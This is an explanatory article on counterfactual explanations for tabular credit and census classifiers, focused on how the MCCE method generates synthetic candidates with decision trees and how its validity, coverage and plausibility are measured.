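# Counterfactual explanations for tabular classifiers by sampling and searching synthetic data, and how they are scored

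## What a counterfactual explanation is and what makes one good

A counterfactual explanation explains an automated decision by showing a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 a year might tell them that it would have offered the loan if they earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed such statements as a way to explain decisions without disclosing how the model works. They were writing about the European Union's data protection law and the dispute over whether it gives people a right to an explanation. They wanted explanations that people with no technical training could use to understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again.

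Much of the work concerns tabular data, meaning a table with one row per person and one column per feature. A feature can be a number (income) or a category (marital status). A classifier is a function fitted to such a table. It turns a row into a score, often a probability between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision. If the desired decision requires a score above 0.5 and the classifier gives a person 0.39, the person gets the undesired decision. The person's original row is the factual, and the altered row is the counterfactual. The explanation covers only this decision, not how the classifier treats other people in general.

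Suppose an applicant is 40 years old and has 3 loans and an income of 45 thousand. The bank subtracts 10 times the number of loans from the income in thousands and approves when the result is at least 30. The applicant scores 45 − 10 × 3 = 15, so the bank refuses. Age is a fixed feature because the applicant can't change it, while income and the number of loans are changeable. Real classifiers are seldom this simple, but with this rule anyone can check by hand whether a proposed counterfactual works.

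### Four demands

*MCCE* (Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the best-known sample-and-search method, lists four requirements for a counterfactual. It should be valid, meaning that the classifier gives it the desired decision. If the applicant pays off one loan and nothing else changes, the score is 25, so that record is not a counterfactual. It should keep the fixed features unchanged, which rules out every record in which the applicant is not 40. It should change few features, and change them only slightly. Finally, it should be plausible, meaning that such a record could occur in the data.

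Redelmeier and colleagues write the last demand as a probability. Let $X^f$ stand for the fixed features, $X^m$ for the changeable ones, and $e$ for the counterfactual. Then

$$p(X^m = e^m \mid X^f = e^f) > \epsilon$$

for some $\epsilon$ greater than zero. For the applicant, this asks how common a given combination of income and loans is among people aged 40. The definition does not fix how small $\epsilon$ may be, so plausibility is a matter of degree, and so is cost. Validity and respect for fixed features are yes-or-no conditions.

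The counterfactual with the fewest changes may not be the most plausible. The applicant needs only one change to get approval, because 3 loans and an income of 60 thousand give a score of exactly 30. But suppose that in the bank's records nearly everyone with 3 loans earns less than 50 thousand, because people who earn more have paid off some of their loans. Incomes of 60 thousand are common, and so are people with 3 loans, but hardly anyone has both. An applicant with 2 loans and an income of 50 thousand also scores 30, and the records may contain many such people, but reaching that profile takes two changes. Either answer is acceptable, since the single change is easier to explain and the double change is probably closer to how household finances move.

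A change that looks easy may also be harder than it seems. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) point out in *CARLA*, a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, that a method treating features as independent will underestimate the effort it asks of people. Income depends on time spent in a job, for instance, so a person who raises one will usually have changed the other. If our applicant needs five years to earn the extra 15 thousand, their age will also change, from 40 to 45.

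Requiring a counterfactual to leave fixed features unchanged suits a person who wants to act on the explanation. For someone who wants to contest the decision, a counterfactual that changes a fixed feature may be the most useful one available. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, using data known to produce classifiers biased against black students. They then looked for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. For the three students the data set codes as white, a different exam score was enough. For the two it codes as black, the closest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant,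 because it shows only some of the things the decision depends on.

### The data sets researchers use

Researchers therefore have to choose the fixed features for each data set. Four data sets recur in the comparisons, and all describe people and money.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Give Me Some Credit, from a 2011 Kaggle competition, covers 150,000 borrowers with 10 numerical features. Its label records whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a payment, according to the description on OpenML. FICO, also called HELOC because its 10,459 applicants wanted home equity lines of credit, has 23 features and a label for customers who paid more than 90 days late. The credit-scoring company FICO released these real, anonymised applications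 for a contest in explainable machine learning, according to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*. German Credit, listed in the UCI Machine Learning Repository as *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), classifies 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks using 20 features.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the popular German Credit file, reports severe errors in how the popular file codes its categories. It also dates the loans to 1973–1975 and notes that the sample contains far more bad credits than the bank had. Judging plausibility by resemblance to the popular file therefore partly measures resemblance to those errors.

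Redelmeier and colleagues hold age and sex fixed in Adult, age in Give Me Some Credit, an outside risk estimate in FICO, and age, sex and the purpose of the loan in German Credit. For one Adult record, they print the counterfactuals from all seven methods they compared. Four change the person's race, most of them along with many other features. These counterfactuals break no constraint, because the experiment did not fix race.

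### Wachter's objective

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a minimisation problem. Write $x$ for the factual, $x'$ for the counterfactual, $f$ for the classifier's score and $y'$ for the score one would like to have:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term is a prediction loss, which grows as the score moves away from the target. The second is the distance between the two records. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance. In practice, one starts with some value of $\lambda$, finds the best $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

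For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a value of that feature and its median:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Suppose this deviation is 20 thousand for income and 1 for the number of loans. Raising the applicant's income by 15 thousand then adds 15/20 = 0.75 to the distance, while paying off two loans adds 2, so the search will change income. With a target score of 30 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the minimum is at an income of 57.5 thousand, where the score is 27.5 and the bank still refuses. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it is at 59.75 thousand. Raising $\lambda$ further brings the income arbitrarily close to 60 thousand but never to it, so the result is valid only if the target is set slightly above the cut-off.

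The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. Squaring the scaled changes before adding them makes the closest point that reaches 30 an income of 57 with 2.7 loans, because squaring penalizes one large change more than two smaller ones. The sum of absolute changes tends to leave most features untouched, which is why Wachter and colleagues prefer it. Their law student example shows the same effect on real data. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under a plain squared distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, far outside the usual range, and an exam score of 20.6. Dividing by each feature's spread changed these to 2.9 and 34.1. The distance they recommend kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

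### Where gradient search runs into trouble

To find the minimum, Wachter and colleagues used Adam, an algorithm normally used to train neural networks. It follows the gradient, that is, the rate at which the objective changes as each feature moves a little. Because such a search can settle in a local minimum, they started it from several random points and kept the best result. (The other results are not wasted, since they can serve as alternative explanations.)

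Gradient-based search works when the score changes smoothly. A decision tree gives the same score to everyone who lands in the same leaf, so a slightly higher income usually doesn't change the score. The gradient is then zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Random forests and XGBoost, which combine many trees, also produce scores that change in steps. Redelmeier and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of optimisation methods, and it is a serious one for tabular data, where tree models are common. Six of the 11 methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues list need a gradient.

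Categorical features cause a different problem. The law school data code race as 0 or 1, but the plain search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0, which match neither category. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, then keeping the closer result. This works for one feature with two values, but with eight such features, as Adult has after simplification, covering every combination would take 256 runs, not counting random restarts. None of the 11 methods listed by Pawelczyk and colleagues accepts a categorical feature with more than two values. To compare such methods, Redelmeier and colleagues had to reduce every categorical feature to two values, the most frequent one and everything else, so a counterfactual could recommend "some other occupation" without naming one.

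The third difficulty is impossible records. For a data set on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues capped each feature at the range seen in the training data, which rules out values such as a grade average of 8.4 but not impossible combinations. In the talk *MCCE* (2026), Aas, one of that method's developers, gives the example of a 17-year-old widowed professor, an absurd combination of individually possible values. Some methods designed for plausibility still produce out-of-range values. CLUE runs a gradient search inside a neural model of the data. For a 20-year-old in Adult, a census extract with nobody under 17, it returned a person aged 11 with a capital loss of −62 dollars.

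Wachter and colleagues defended their method's treatment of features as unrelated. They argued that an explanation can help a person spot errors in their file, and that errors in separate entries may well be independent. They also argued that a causal model of how the features influence one another is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. Both arguments are fair, but they apply better to checking and contesting a decision than to advising someone what to do next. Wachter and colleagues also warn that in image recognition, changes too small to see can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and that finding such a change is mathematically the same problem as finding a counterfactual. They conclude that whether the altered record comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

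### Four families of methods

Redelmeier and colleagues follow the survey literature in sorting methods into four families. Optimisation methods define a loss like Wachter's and minimise it. Heuristic search methods have much the same goal but make a series of local choices, which is usually faster but may miss the best answer. Surrogate-tree methods fit a decision tree that imitates the classifier and derive counterfactuals from its branches, but the tree may disagree with the classifier. Instance-based methods search a collection of records and, among those with the desired decision, return the one most similar to the factual.

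Sample-and-search methods are instance-based, but the records they search are synthetic. MCCE learns from the data how the changeable features vary, generates a large table of synthetic people for the applicant, and searches that table. The classifier only has to score rows, so it can be a neural network or a forest of trees. Every row has the applicant's age of 40, and MCCE copies each value in the other columns from some real person, so the number of loans is always a whole number.

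A counterfactual found by searching a synthetic table depends on what the table contains. If the generative model has learned the relationship between income and loans poorly, the table will contain unlikely people, and the search may well pick one of them. The table may also lack the closest counterfactual. If it includes someone with 2 loans and an income of 50 and someone with 3 loans and an income of 64, but nobody with 3 loans and an income of exactly 60, the search will return one of the first two.

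## Learning how the changeable features vary given the fixed ones

MCCE first fits a model of how the changeable features vary among people with given fixed features. It does this once, on the training records, and reuses the model for every factual.

### A chain of one-variable distributions

Let $q$ be the number of changeable features and $u$ the number of fixed ones. Let $Y$ be the classifier's decision on a record, 1 for the desired decision and 0 otherwise. MCCE needs the joint distribution of all the changeable features given the fixed features and $Y = 1$. The chain rule of probability splits that distribution into $q$ factors:

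$$p(X^m \mid X^f, Y) = \prod_{i=1}^{q} p(X^m_i \mid X^f, Y, X^m_1, \dots, X^m_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the distribution of one changeable feature given the fixed features, the decision and the changeable features earlier in the chain. The chain rule is exact for any distribution and any order of the features, and it does not require any of them to be independent.

In the loan example, age is fixed and the chain has two links:

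$$p(\text{loans}, \text{income} \mid \text{age}, Y) = p(\text{loans} \mid \text{age}, Y) \times p(\text{income} \mid \text{age}, Y, \text{loans})$$

Suppose the bank's records contain ten approved people aged 40:

| Number of loans | Incomes (thousands) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31, 38 |
| 1 | 42, 45, 49 |
| 2 | 50, 52, 55 |
| 3 | 61, 64 |

Three of the ten people have 2 loans, and one of those three earns 50 thousand. Multiplying 3/10 by 1/3 gives 1/10, the share of the ten who have both 2 loans and an income of 50 thousand.

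Redelmeier and colleagues use the chain because a distribution with a single dependent variable is much easier to model than one with many. A table with 20 features that each take five values has $5^{20}$ possible rows, about 95 trillion, and German Credit has only 1,000 records from which to estimate how common each one is. A single link involves the frequencies of only one feature's five values. But the last link still conditions on the other 19 features, and hardly any two people match on all of them. The method that estimates the links therefore has to pool people who are similar in the respects that matter for the feature being modelled.

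### A decision tree as a list of values

Redelmeier and colleagues considered standard parametric distributions, copulas (functions that combine one-variable distributions into a joint one) and neural networks for modeling the changeable features given the fixed ones. They chose decision trees, which are fast, handle numerical and categorical features together, capture interactions between features, and don't require rescaling the data.

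The trees are CART (classification and regression trees). CART starts with all the training records and splits them on the yes-or-no condition on an earlier feature that best separates them by the feature being predicted, then repeats this within each group. If the predicted feature is numeric, the best split is the one that leaves the smallest total squared difference from the group means. If it is categorical, MCCE uses the Gini index, $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of category $c$ in the group. A group of four homeowners and one tenant has an index of 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, and a group of only homeowners has an index of 0.

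Take the tree that predicts income, and suppose its earlier splits have brought the ten approved 40-year-olds together in one group. They have the same age and the same decision, so only the number of loans can separate them. Redelmeier and colleagues require at least five records in each leaf, and the only split that respects this puts people with 0 or 1 loans on one side and people with 2 or 3 on the other. The squared differences from the mean add up to 924 before the split and 331 after it. The two leaves are:

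- 0 or 1 loans: incomes of 31, 38, 42, 45 and 49
- 2 or 3 loans: incomes of 50, 52, 55, 61 and 64

MCCE keeps every income in a leaf. If the bank only wanted to predict income, it would use the leaf's average, which is 56.4 for the second one. To give an income to an invented 40-year-old with 2 loans, MCCE draws one of the five incomes in the second leaf, each with probability 1/5. The tree that predicts the number of loans works the same way. Since the ten people are identical in age and decision, that tree can't split them, so its one leaf holds all ten loan counts.

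The second leaf mixes people with 2 loans and people with 3, so an invented person with 3 loans can get an income of 50 thousand, although the real people with 3 loans earn 61 and 64 thousand. That row scores 50 − 30 = 20 and the bank would refuse it, even though MCCE drew it from approved records only. Over both trees, the bank would approve 76% of the rows drawn for an approved 40-year-old, so MCCE still has to run the classifier on every row afterwards.

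With a minimum leaf size of two records, the tree could give each loan count its own leaf. Every generated row would then be valid, but every pair of loan count and income would also belong to a real person. Without any split, income would be independent of the number of loans, and only 63% of the rows would be valid. With leaves of five records, there are twenty possible pairs. Ten belong to real people, five are new and valid (2 loans with an income of 61, for instance), and five are new and invalid. A smaller minimum leaf size therefore brings the generator closer to copying real people, while a larger one brings it closer to sampling each column independently.

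Redelmeier and colleagues require at least five records per leaf but set no other limit on the depth of the trees. For a numeric feature, CART usually keeps splitting until another split would leave fewer than five records on one side, so most leaves are small unless many records have the same values for the earlier features. Trees this deep normally fit noise and predict poorly, but that matters less here because MCCE draws at random from the leaf instead of using a single predicted value.

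Squared error, however, compares only group means. It therefore does not favor separating a group whose incomes all lie near 55 thousand from one in which half earn 30 thousand and half earn 80 thousand, even though a generator should produce very different incomes for the two groups.

### What copying values does to the rows

Every value in a generated row is one that some real person had, which other generators do not guarantee. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) report in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* that an Adult table generated by TabSyn, a neural diffusion model, contained fractional education levels, though the real column holds only whole numbers. Jullum also worked on MCCE.

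A value copied from a real person can still be an unlikely match for the other features. For a 20-year-old in the Adult dataset with no capital gain, MCCE returned a counterfactual with a capital gain of 34,095 dollars. The leaf that supplied this value may have held mostly older people, since the tree splits on age only where that reduces its error.

The trees also reproduce errors in the data. In an experiment shown in Aas's 2026 talk, Redelmeier and colleagues applied MCCE to a random forest that predicted the onset of diabetes in a data set of 768 Pima Indians. They kept age, number of pregnancies and a genetic risk score fixed, and looked for changes that would bring the predicted probability below 0.2. Two of the five counterfactuals they printed have the same insulin value, 102.5. The original file lacked 374 of the 768 insulin values, and someone had filled these in before the experiment.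 So 102.5 is probably a filled-in value, and the advice to reach it a result of how the gaps were filled.

Copying also tends to change features with many distinct values. Adult includes a census weight, the number of people in the population that a record represents. A leaf is unlikely to contain the applicant's exact weight, so nearly every generated row changes it. All five counterfactuals have a new census weight in the worked example for *mccepy* (2022), a Python package from Norsk Regnesentral, where MCCE's developers work. So do all four that Kapar and colleagues generated with MCCE for one record. They say the weight must adjust when other features change. The small chance of drawing an exact match is a simpler explanation, and it applies equally to incomes recorded to the dollar.

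### The classifier's decision as an extra column

The variable $Y$ is the classifier's decision for each training record, not the true label, which in credit data records whether the person repaid. MCCE runs the classifier on every training record, checks whether the score falls in the desired range, and adds the result as a column that the trees can split on.

Suppose a past customer aged 40, with 3 loans and an income of 45 thousand, repaid everything. The true label is good, but the rule gives 15 and the bank refuses anyone with that profile. Trees fitted to the true label would count such people as examples of the desired outcome, and MCCE would generate many rows that the classifier then rejects. Trees fitted to the classifier's decision place this customer among the refused. The choice of label matters more when the classifier is less accurate. Redelmeier and colleagues measured accuracy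 by the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It was 0.90 on Adult but only 0.76 on FICO, so the true label and the classifier's decision must disagree often on FICO. In the *mccepy* example, Norsk Regnesentral deletes the true income label before fitting the trees and passes the classifier in separately.

Adding the column makes approved rows more likely but does not guarantee them. A tree can split on other features instead of $Y$, and one that never splits on $Y$ mixes approved and refused people in its leaves. Even a tree that does split on it may mix people whose other features differ, as in the leaf with 2 or 3 loans. Still, on Adult, adding the column raised the share of generated rows that were both distinct and valid from about 25% to 86%.

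Fitting the trees with the decision as a column also ties the generator to one classifier. If the bank retrains its model or raises its cut-off, that column changes, and MCCE has to fit the trees again. The bank could keep using trees fitted without the decision, because they describe only the customers.

### From the 2021 version to the 2024 version

The original MCCE had no decision variable. In their 2021 preprint, Redelmeier and colleagues modelled the changeable features given only the fixed ones, and relied on the candidate table being large enough to contain some valid rows. They also used conditional inference trees, which choose the feature to split on by statistically testing whether it is related to the feature being predicted. Such a tree normally stops splitting when no test finds a significant relationship, which helps it avoid splitting on noise. CART with a minimum of five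 records has no such test and will usually have smaller leaves.

For the 2024 journal version, Redelmeier and colleagues switched to CART. They cite its ability to handle many features, its record in generating synthetic data, and theoretical results showing that its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate. They don't compare the two kinds of tree on the same task, so we can't attribute the improvement between versions to CART. The decision variable is the only part of the change they tested separately.

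The two versions also differ in the number of trees. The preprint has $q$ trees, one per changeable feature. The 2024 text and its sampling algorithm have $q - 1$, although the formula in that text has $q$ factors. In the loan example, that would mean one tree for two changeable features. The algorithm starts with $u$ fixed columns and adds one per tree, so it would end with $u + q - 1$ columns, but its stated output has $u + q$.

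The count of $q - 1$ trees is probably left over from the case with no fixed features and no decision variable. In that case, the first feature has nothing before it to condition on, so one can draw it directly from its own column, and only the other $q - 1$ features need trees. In Aas's slides, sampling starts at the second feature when nothing is fixed, and at the first changeable feature otherwise. The method in the 2024 paper always conditions on the decision, so it needs one tree for each changeable feature. This agrees with the paper's illustration, in which MCCE fits a tree to each of two changeable features, and with the *mccepy* example, which fills in all eight changeable features.

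In practice there can be even more trees. The *mccepy* example first converts each categorical feature into 0/1 columns, one for every category except the first. If each column then gets its own tree, a feature with four categories takes three trees, and a leaf that mixes people with different occupations could assign one person two occupations at once. The main experiments avoid this because their categorical features have only two values.

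### Origins in official statistics

The technique comes from statistical disclosure control, which statistical agencies use to publish data about people without exposing them. An agency can replace sensitive or identifying values with draws from a model and leave the other columns as they are. Researchers can then analyse the table and get results much like those from the original. According to synthpop's documentation on Quantargo, Reiter suggested CART for this purpose in 2005. Synthpop is an R package for making such tables, and MCCE's settings closely resemble its defaults.

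*An empirical evaluation of easily implemented, nonparametric methods for generating synthetic datasets* (Drechsler and Reiter, 2011) compared several generators in a repeated-sampling simulation, using a sample from the 2002 Ugandan census. Generators based on regression trees gave reliable estimates with a low risk of disclosure, and Drechsler and Reiter judged them easy for agencies to implement. Redelmeier and colleagues cite this study as evidence that CART reproduces population means and variances well.

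MCCE works in nearly the same way as an agency making synthetic data, keeping a person's fixed features and drawing the others. An agency needs its table as a whole to give the right averages, so a few strange rows among thousands do little harm. But MCCE gives each person a single row, which may be one of the strange ones.

The two uses also call for different leaf sizes. The synthpop documentation recommends larger leaves and smoothing to protect against disclosure. Smoothing replaces a recorded number with one drawn from a distribution around it. MCCE uses neither. Larger leaves would weaken the relationships between features that make a row plausible, and smoothing would produce values that nobody in the data had.

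### The order of the chain and rare combinations

The chain rule holds for any order of the features, so with perfect estimates the order would not matter. It doesn't matter in the small example either, where drawing income first and the number of loans second gives the same twenty pairs with the same probabilities.

In longer chains, though, the number of records limits how many features a tree can use. German Credit has 1,000 records, so a tree with at least five in each leaf has at most 200 leaves. If the tree is balanced, a record passes through about eight splits before reaching a leaf. Redelmeier and colleagues hold three of the 20 features fixed, which leaves 17 in the chain. The tree for the last one can choose among 20 columns: the three fixed features, the decision and the other 16 changeable features. At least twelve of them play no part in placing any given record. CART chooses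 splits on the strongest relationships, so the trees lose weaker ones first, especially for features late in the chain.

An error in one feature also affects the features generated after it. Suppose a synthetic person has 3 loans and an income of 50 thousand, a combination that no approved record contains, and the next feature is savings. The tree will still place this person in some leaf and draw a savings value from people with other profiles, and the row will contain no sign that this value is a guess.

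Redelmeier and colleagues used the order in which the columns appeared in each data set. They suggest that placing the most correlated features first might bring the generated data closer to the real data, but they did not test this. The suggestion makes sense, since features near the start compete with few others for splits. The column order is easy to overlook because ordinary preprocessing can change it. The *mccepy* example code, for instance, moves all the numeric columns ahead of the categorical ones.

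Unusual fixed features cause a similar problem. If the bank has never approved anyone aged 19, the tree that predicts loans for an approved 19-year-old has no matching records and may use a leaf full of people in their twenties. The resulting row would combine the applicant's age with older people's finances. MCCE guarantees that the age stays at 19, but not that the rest of the row suits that age.

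Kapar and colleagues found this kind of weakness in the table from TabSyn. They trained a detector to separate real records from generated ones, and the jobs most useful for telling them apart were rare ones, such as the armed forces and protective services. One generated person was a 17-year-old with an education level of 4, meaning seventh or eighth grade. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds in the data have that level, and the average age of people who do is 49. Kapar and colleagues then applied MCCE to the detector and found that raising the education level from 4 to 8 and changing the census weight was enough to make the record pass as real. TabSyn is not a tree model, so its errors are not the same as MCCE's, but any generator has fewer examples to learn from where the data are sparse.

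### How closely the generated data match the real data

To check the trees, Redelmeier and colleagues generated 10,000 rows for FICO and compared them with the real data. The histogram of each generated feature was very close to the real one, and the differences in correlation between every pair of features were small.

Matching histograms is a weak test here because the trees draw from recorded values, and even a generator that shuffled each column separately would pass. The correlations are more informative, because shuffling would destroy them, but they average over the whole table. In Adult, the correlation between age and education is only 0.03, yet Kapar and colleagues found 0.54 among people aged 20 or younger, most of whom are progressing through school. A generator could reproduce the overall correlation and still pair a 17-year-old with the wrong education. FICO is also an easy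 case for this test, since 21 of its 23 features are numeric.

The discriminator test evaluates all the features together. Redelmeier and colleagues trained a random forest to tell generated rows from real ones and measured its accuracy on new rows, averaged over five random seeds. A forest that can't tell them apart will be right about half the time.

When the mixture contains equal numbers of real and generated rows, the fraction of real rows that the forest labels as real exceeds the fraction of generated rows that it labels as real by $2a - 1$, where $a$ is its accuracy. For example, if the forest labels 62.8% of real rows and 37.2% of generated rows as real, its accuracy is 62.8% and the gap is 25.6 percentage points. Apart from sampling error, the two distributions must differ by at least this gap.

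| Data set | Discriminator accuracy | Smallest possible gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 62.8% | 25.6 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 56.5% | 13.0 |
| FICO | 59.1% | 18.2 |
| German Credit | 55.7% | 11.4 |

These are good results for generated tables. Redelmeier and colleagues note that the figures for Adult and FICO are below the lowest that Borisov and colleagues reported for the same data sets in a 2023 paper on generating tables with language models. The generated rows can still sometimes be told apart from real ones, and a better detector would probably find more differences. Across six generators and eleven data sets, Kapar and colleagues found that tuned XGBoost consistently detected generated rows better than a random forest did. They warn that low accuracy may come from a weak detector as well as from good data. This caution applies most to German Credit, which has the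 lowest accuracy of the four data sets but only 1,000 real records for a forest to learn from.

From these tests, Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to tell MCCE's counterfactuals from the underlying data. But they tested generated rows in bulk, whereas MCCE selects a row as a counterfactual because it is close to a refused applicant. Approved people who closely resemble refused ones may be scarce in the training data, so the trees may have the least data in the region where MCCE selects counterfactuals. In the loan example, a generator could model people with no loans almost perfectly and approved people with three loans poorly, and the applicant with three loans would be shown only rows from the poorly modelled group.

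## Drawing the candidate table: conditioning on the decision, number of samples and computing time

After fitting the trees, MCCE draws a candidate table for each refused person. The only number the user chooses is K, the number of rows in the table. Redelmeier and colleagues use 1,000 unless they state otherwise. The "Monte Carlo" in the method's name refers to this step, because Monte Carlo methods rely on random sampling.

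### Filling the table one column at a time

The applicant is 40, has 3 loans and earns 45 thousand. To draw a table of seven rows, MCCE works as follows:

1. It copies the fixed values K times, which gives seven rows that contain only the age, 40.
2. It adds a column for the decision and enters 1, for "approved", in every row.
3. It takes the tree for the first changeable feature, the number of loans. Each row starts at the top of the tree and follows the branches that match its values until it reaches a leaf.
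4. It picks one of the training records in that leaf at random and copies that person's number of loans into the row.
5. When all seven rows have a number of loans, this becomes a new column. MCCE repeats steps 3 and 4 with the tree for income, which can now split on the number of loans as well.
6. After the last changeable feature, it deletes the decision column.

The ten approved 40-year-olds in the earlier example were few enough to list. Suppose the bank now fits the trees to all its records, so that a leaf can also hold people slightly younger or older and contains other incomes. One draw of seven candidates, written as (loans, income in thousands), might be (1, 50), (3, 62), (1, 45), (3, 70), (2, 48), (0, 52) and (0, 70). The bank's rule gives them these scores:

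| Age | Loans | Income | Score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 50 | 40 | approve |
| 40 | 3 | 62 | 32 | approve |
| 40 | 1 | 45 | 35 | approve |
| 40 | 3 | 70 | 40 | approve |
| 40 | 2 | 48 | 28 | refuse |
| 40 | 0 | 52 | 52 | approve |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 70 | approve |

The rows are independent of each other, so a large table can contain the same row many times.

MCCE saves time by sending identical rows down a tree together. At the first tree, all seven rows consist of a 40 and a 1, so MCCE finds the leaf once and draws seven values from it. At the second tree, the rows have four different loan counts, so it finds a leaf four times. Once a column with many distinct values has been added, such as the census weight in Adult, this saves little time because hardly any two rows are identical. Placing features with few distinct values first should therefore make sampling faster,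 although the order also affects how well the trees capture the relationships between features.

### Why fixed features stay fixed, and who can share a table

MCCE has no tree for age and doesn't change the age column after step 1, so the age stays at 40 no matter how poor the trees are or which classifier the bank uses.

This guarantee covers only the features that the bank declared fixed before it fitted the trees. If the applicant says they can't pay off any loans this year, MCCE can also copy their 3 loans into every row, because the number of loans comes right after age in the chain. It can then go straight to the income tree, which already takes the number of loans into account. If instead the applicant can't change their income, the existing trees are less useful because the tree for loans ignores income. The bank would have to fit a new chain with income near the start, or draw a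 very large table and keep only the rows with an income of 45 thousand.

None of the six steps uses the applicant's 3 loans or income of 45 thousand. MCCE uses those only later, to decide which candidate is closest. Every refused 40-year-old therefore gets rows from the same distribution, and Redelmeier and colleagues point out that people with the same fixed values can share one table. Sharing saves less work when more features are fixed. Only age is fixed in Give Me Some Credit, so 1,000 people probably need fewer than a hundred tables. In German Credit, age, sex and the purpose of the loan are all fixed, and few of the 200 people in the experiment will match on all three.

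### The chance that a table contains a valid row

Conditioning on the decision makes approval likely but not certain. The bank would refuse one of the seven candidates, the person with 2 loans and an income of 48 thousand. That income probably came from someone with 1 loan who was in the same leaf as people with 2 loans.

Let $p$ be the probability that a row drawn for a given set of fixed values is valid. Each row is invalid with probability $1 - p$, and the rows are independent, so all $K$ are invalid with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that the table contains at least one valid row is therefore

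$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With the trees fitted to ten people, $p$ was 0.76. A three-row table then contains a valid row 98.6% of the time, and about one in 20,000 seven-row tables contains none. If $p$ were only 0.01, a seven-row table would contain a valid row only 7% of the time, and the bank would need 459 rows for a 99% chance.

The table depends only on the fixed values, so $p$ does too. All refused 40-year-olds have the same $p$, while refused 20-year-olds may have a much lower one. This makes the average of $p$ a poor guide to coverage, the share of people who get any counterfactual. Suppose $p$ is 0.49 for half of the applicants and 0.01 for the other half, which makes the average 0.25. For K = 10, putting the average into the formula gives a coverage of 94%. The true coverage is 55%, because nearly everyone in the first half gets a valid row but only about 10% of the second half does.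 The first half's surplus of valid rows doesn't help the second half. This happens because $(1-p)^K$ is a convex function of $p$, so its average over people is at least as large as its value at the average $p$.

$p$ may also be zero for some groups. If a bank's classifier refuses everyone under 21 whatever their finances, no table for a 20-year-old will contain a valid row, because the only counterfactuals for that person change their age.

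### What the decision variable adds

Redelmeier and colleagues measured how much the decision variable contributes with an ablation, running MCCE with and without it at several values of K. They used 1,000 people from Adult whom the classifier predicted to earn 50,000 dollars or less. The table gives the number of people who received a counterfactual. The last column gives the number that the formula predicts if everyone has a $p$ of 0.25, which is roughly the share of rows that were distinct and valid without the decision variable. With the decision variable, that share was 86%.

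| K | With the decision | Without it | Predicted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 633 | 944 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 837 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 875 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 974 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without the decision variable, MCCE needed a K of 5,000 to find a counterfactual for everyone, and with it 50 was enough. The version without it did much worse than the average of 25% would suggest, so $p$ must vary a lot between people. (The 25% leaves out duplicate rows, so the true average of $p$ is probably higher and the predictions are, if anything, too low.)

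The results also show roughly how low $p$ can be. At K = 1,000, 26 people still had no valid row. Someone with a $p$ of 1% would have no valid row in only about one of every 23,000 tables, so for most of these 26 people $p$ must have been closer to 0.1%. Redelmeier and colleagues don't report who these people were. They may well have been among the youngest, since few people of 18 or 20 earn more than 50,000 dollars and a generator that ignores the decision will mostly produce typical people of that age.

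The training data may contain hardly any approved people of that age, so some of the gain in coverage may come from answers based on very little data. A method that returned nothing in these cases would have lower coverage, but the person might not be worse off.

Conditioning on the decision also brings the counterfactuals closer to the factual. The usual measures of distance are L0, the number of features that change, and L1, the total size of the changes with every feature on a common scale. At K = 1,000, the average L0 was 2.70 with the decision variable and 3.19 without it, and the average L1 was 0.56 with it and 1.00 without it. Without the decision variable, MCCE needed K = 25,000 to bring L1 down to 0.55. The comparison at small K probably understates the benefit, because each average includes only the people who got a counterfactual. At K = 10, the average without the decision variable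 covers the 633 people for whom valid rows were easiest to find.

Leaving out the decision variable saved little time at K = 1,000. Fitting took 3.87 seconds without it and 3.80 with it, and sampling took 5.56 seconds instead of 4.39. Redelmeier and colleagues explain that the trees can grow larger without the decision variable because the remaining features carry less information. The search took 4.92 seconds instead of 7.23 because there were fewer valid rows to compare. But at the smallest K that gave everyone a counterfactual, MCCE took 33 seconds in total without the decision variable and 10 with it.

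These figures are consistent with the change between the two versions of the method. For the 2021 preprint, which lacked the decision variable, Redelmeier and colleagues drew 50,000 rows per person, and explaining 1,000 people from Adult took 39 minutes. The 2024 version takes 15 seconds at its usual K of 1,000, but the trees and probably the code also changed, so we can't attribute all of the speedup to the decision variable.

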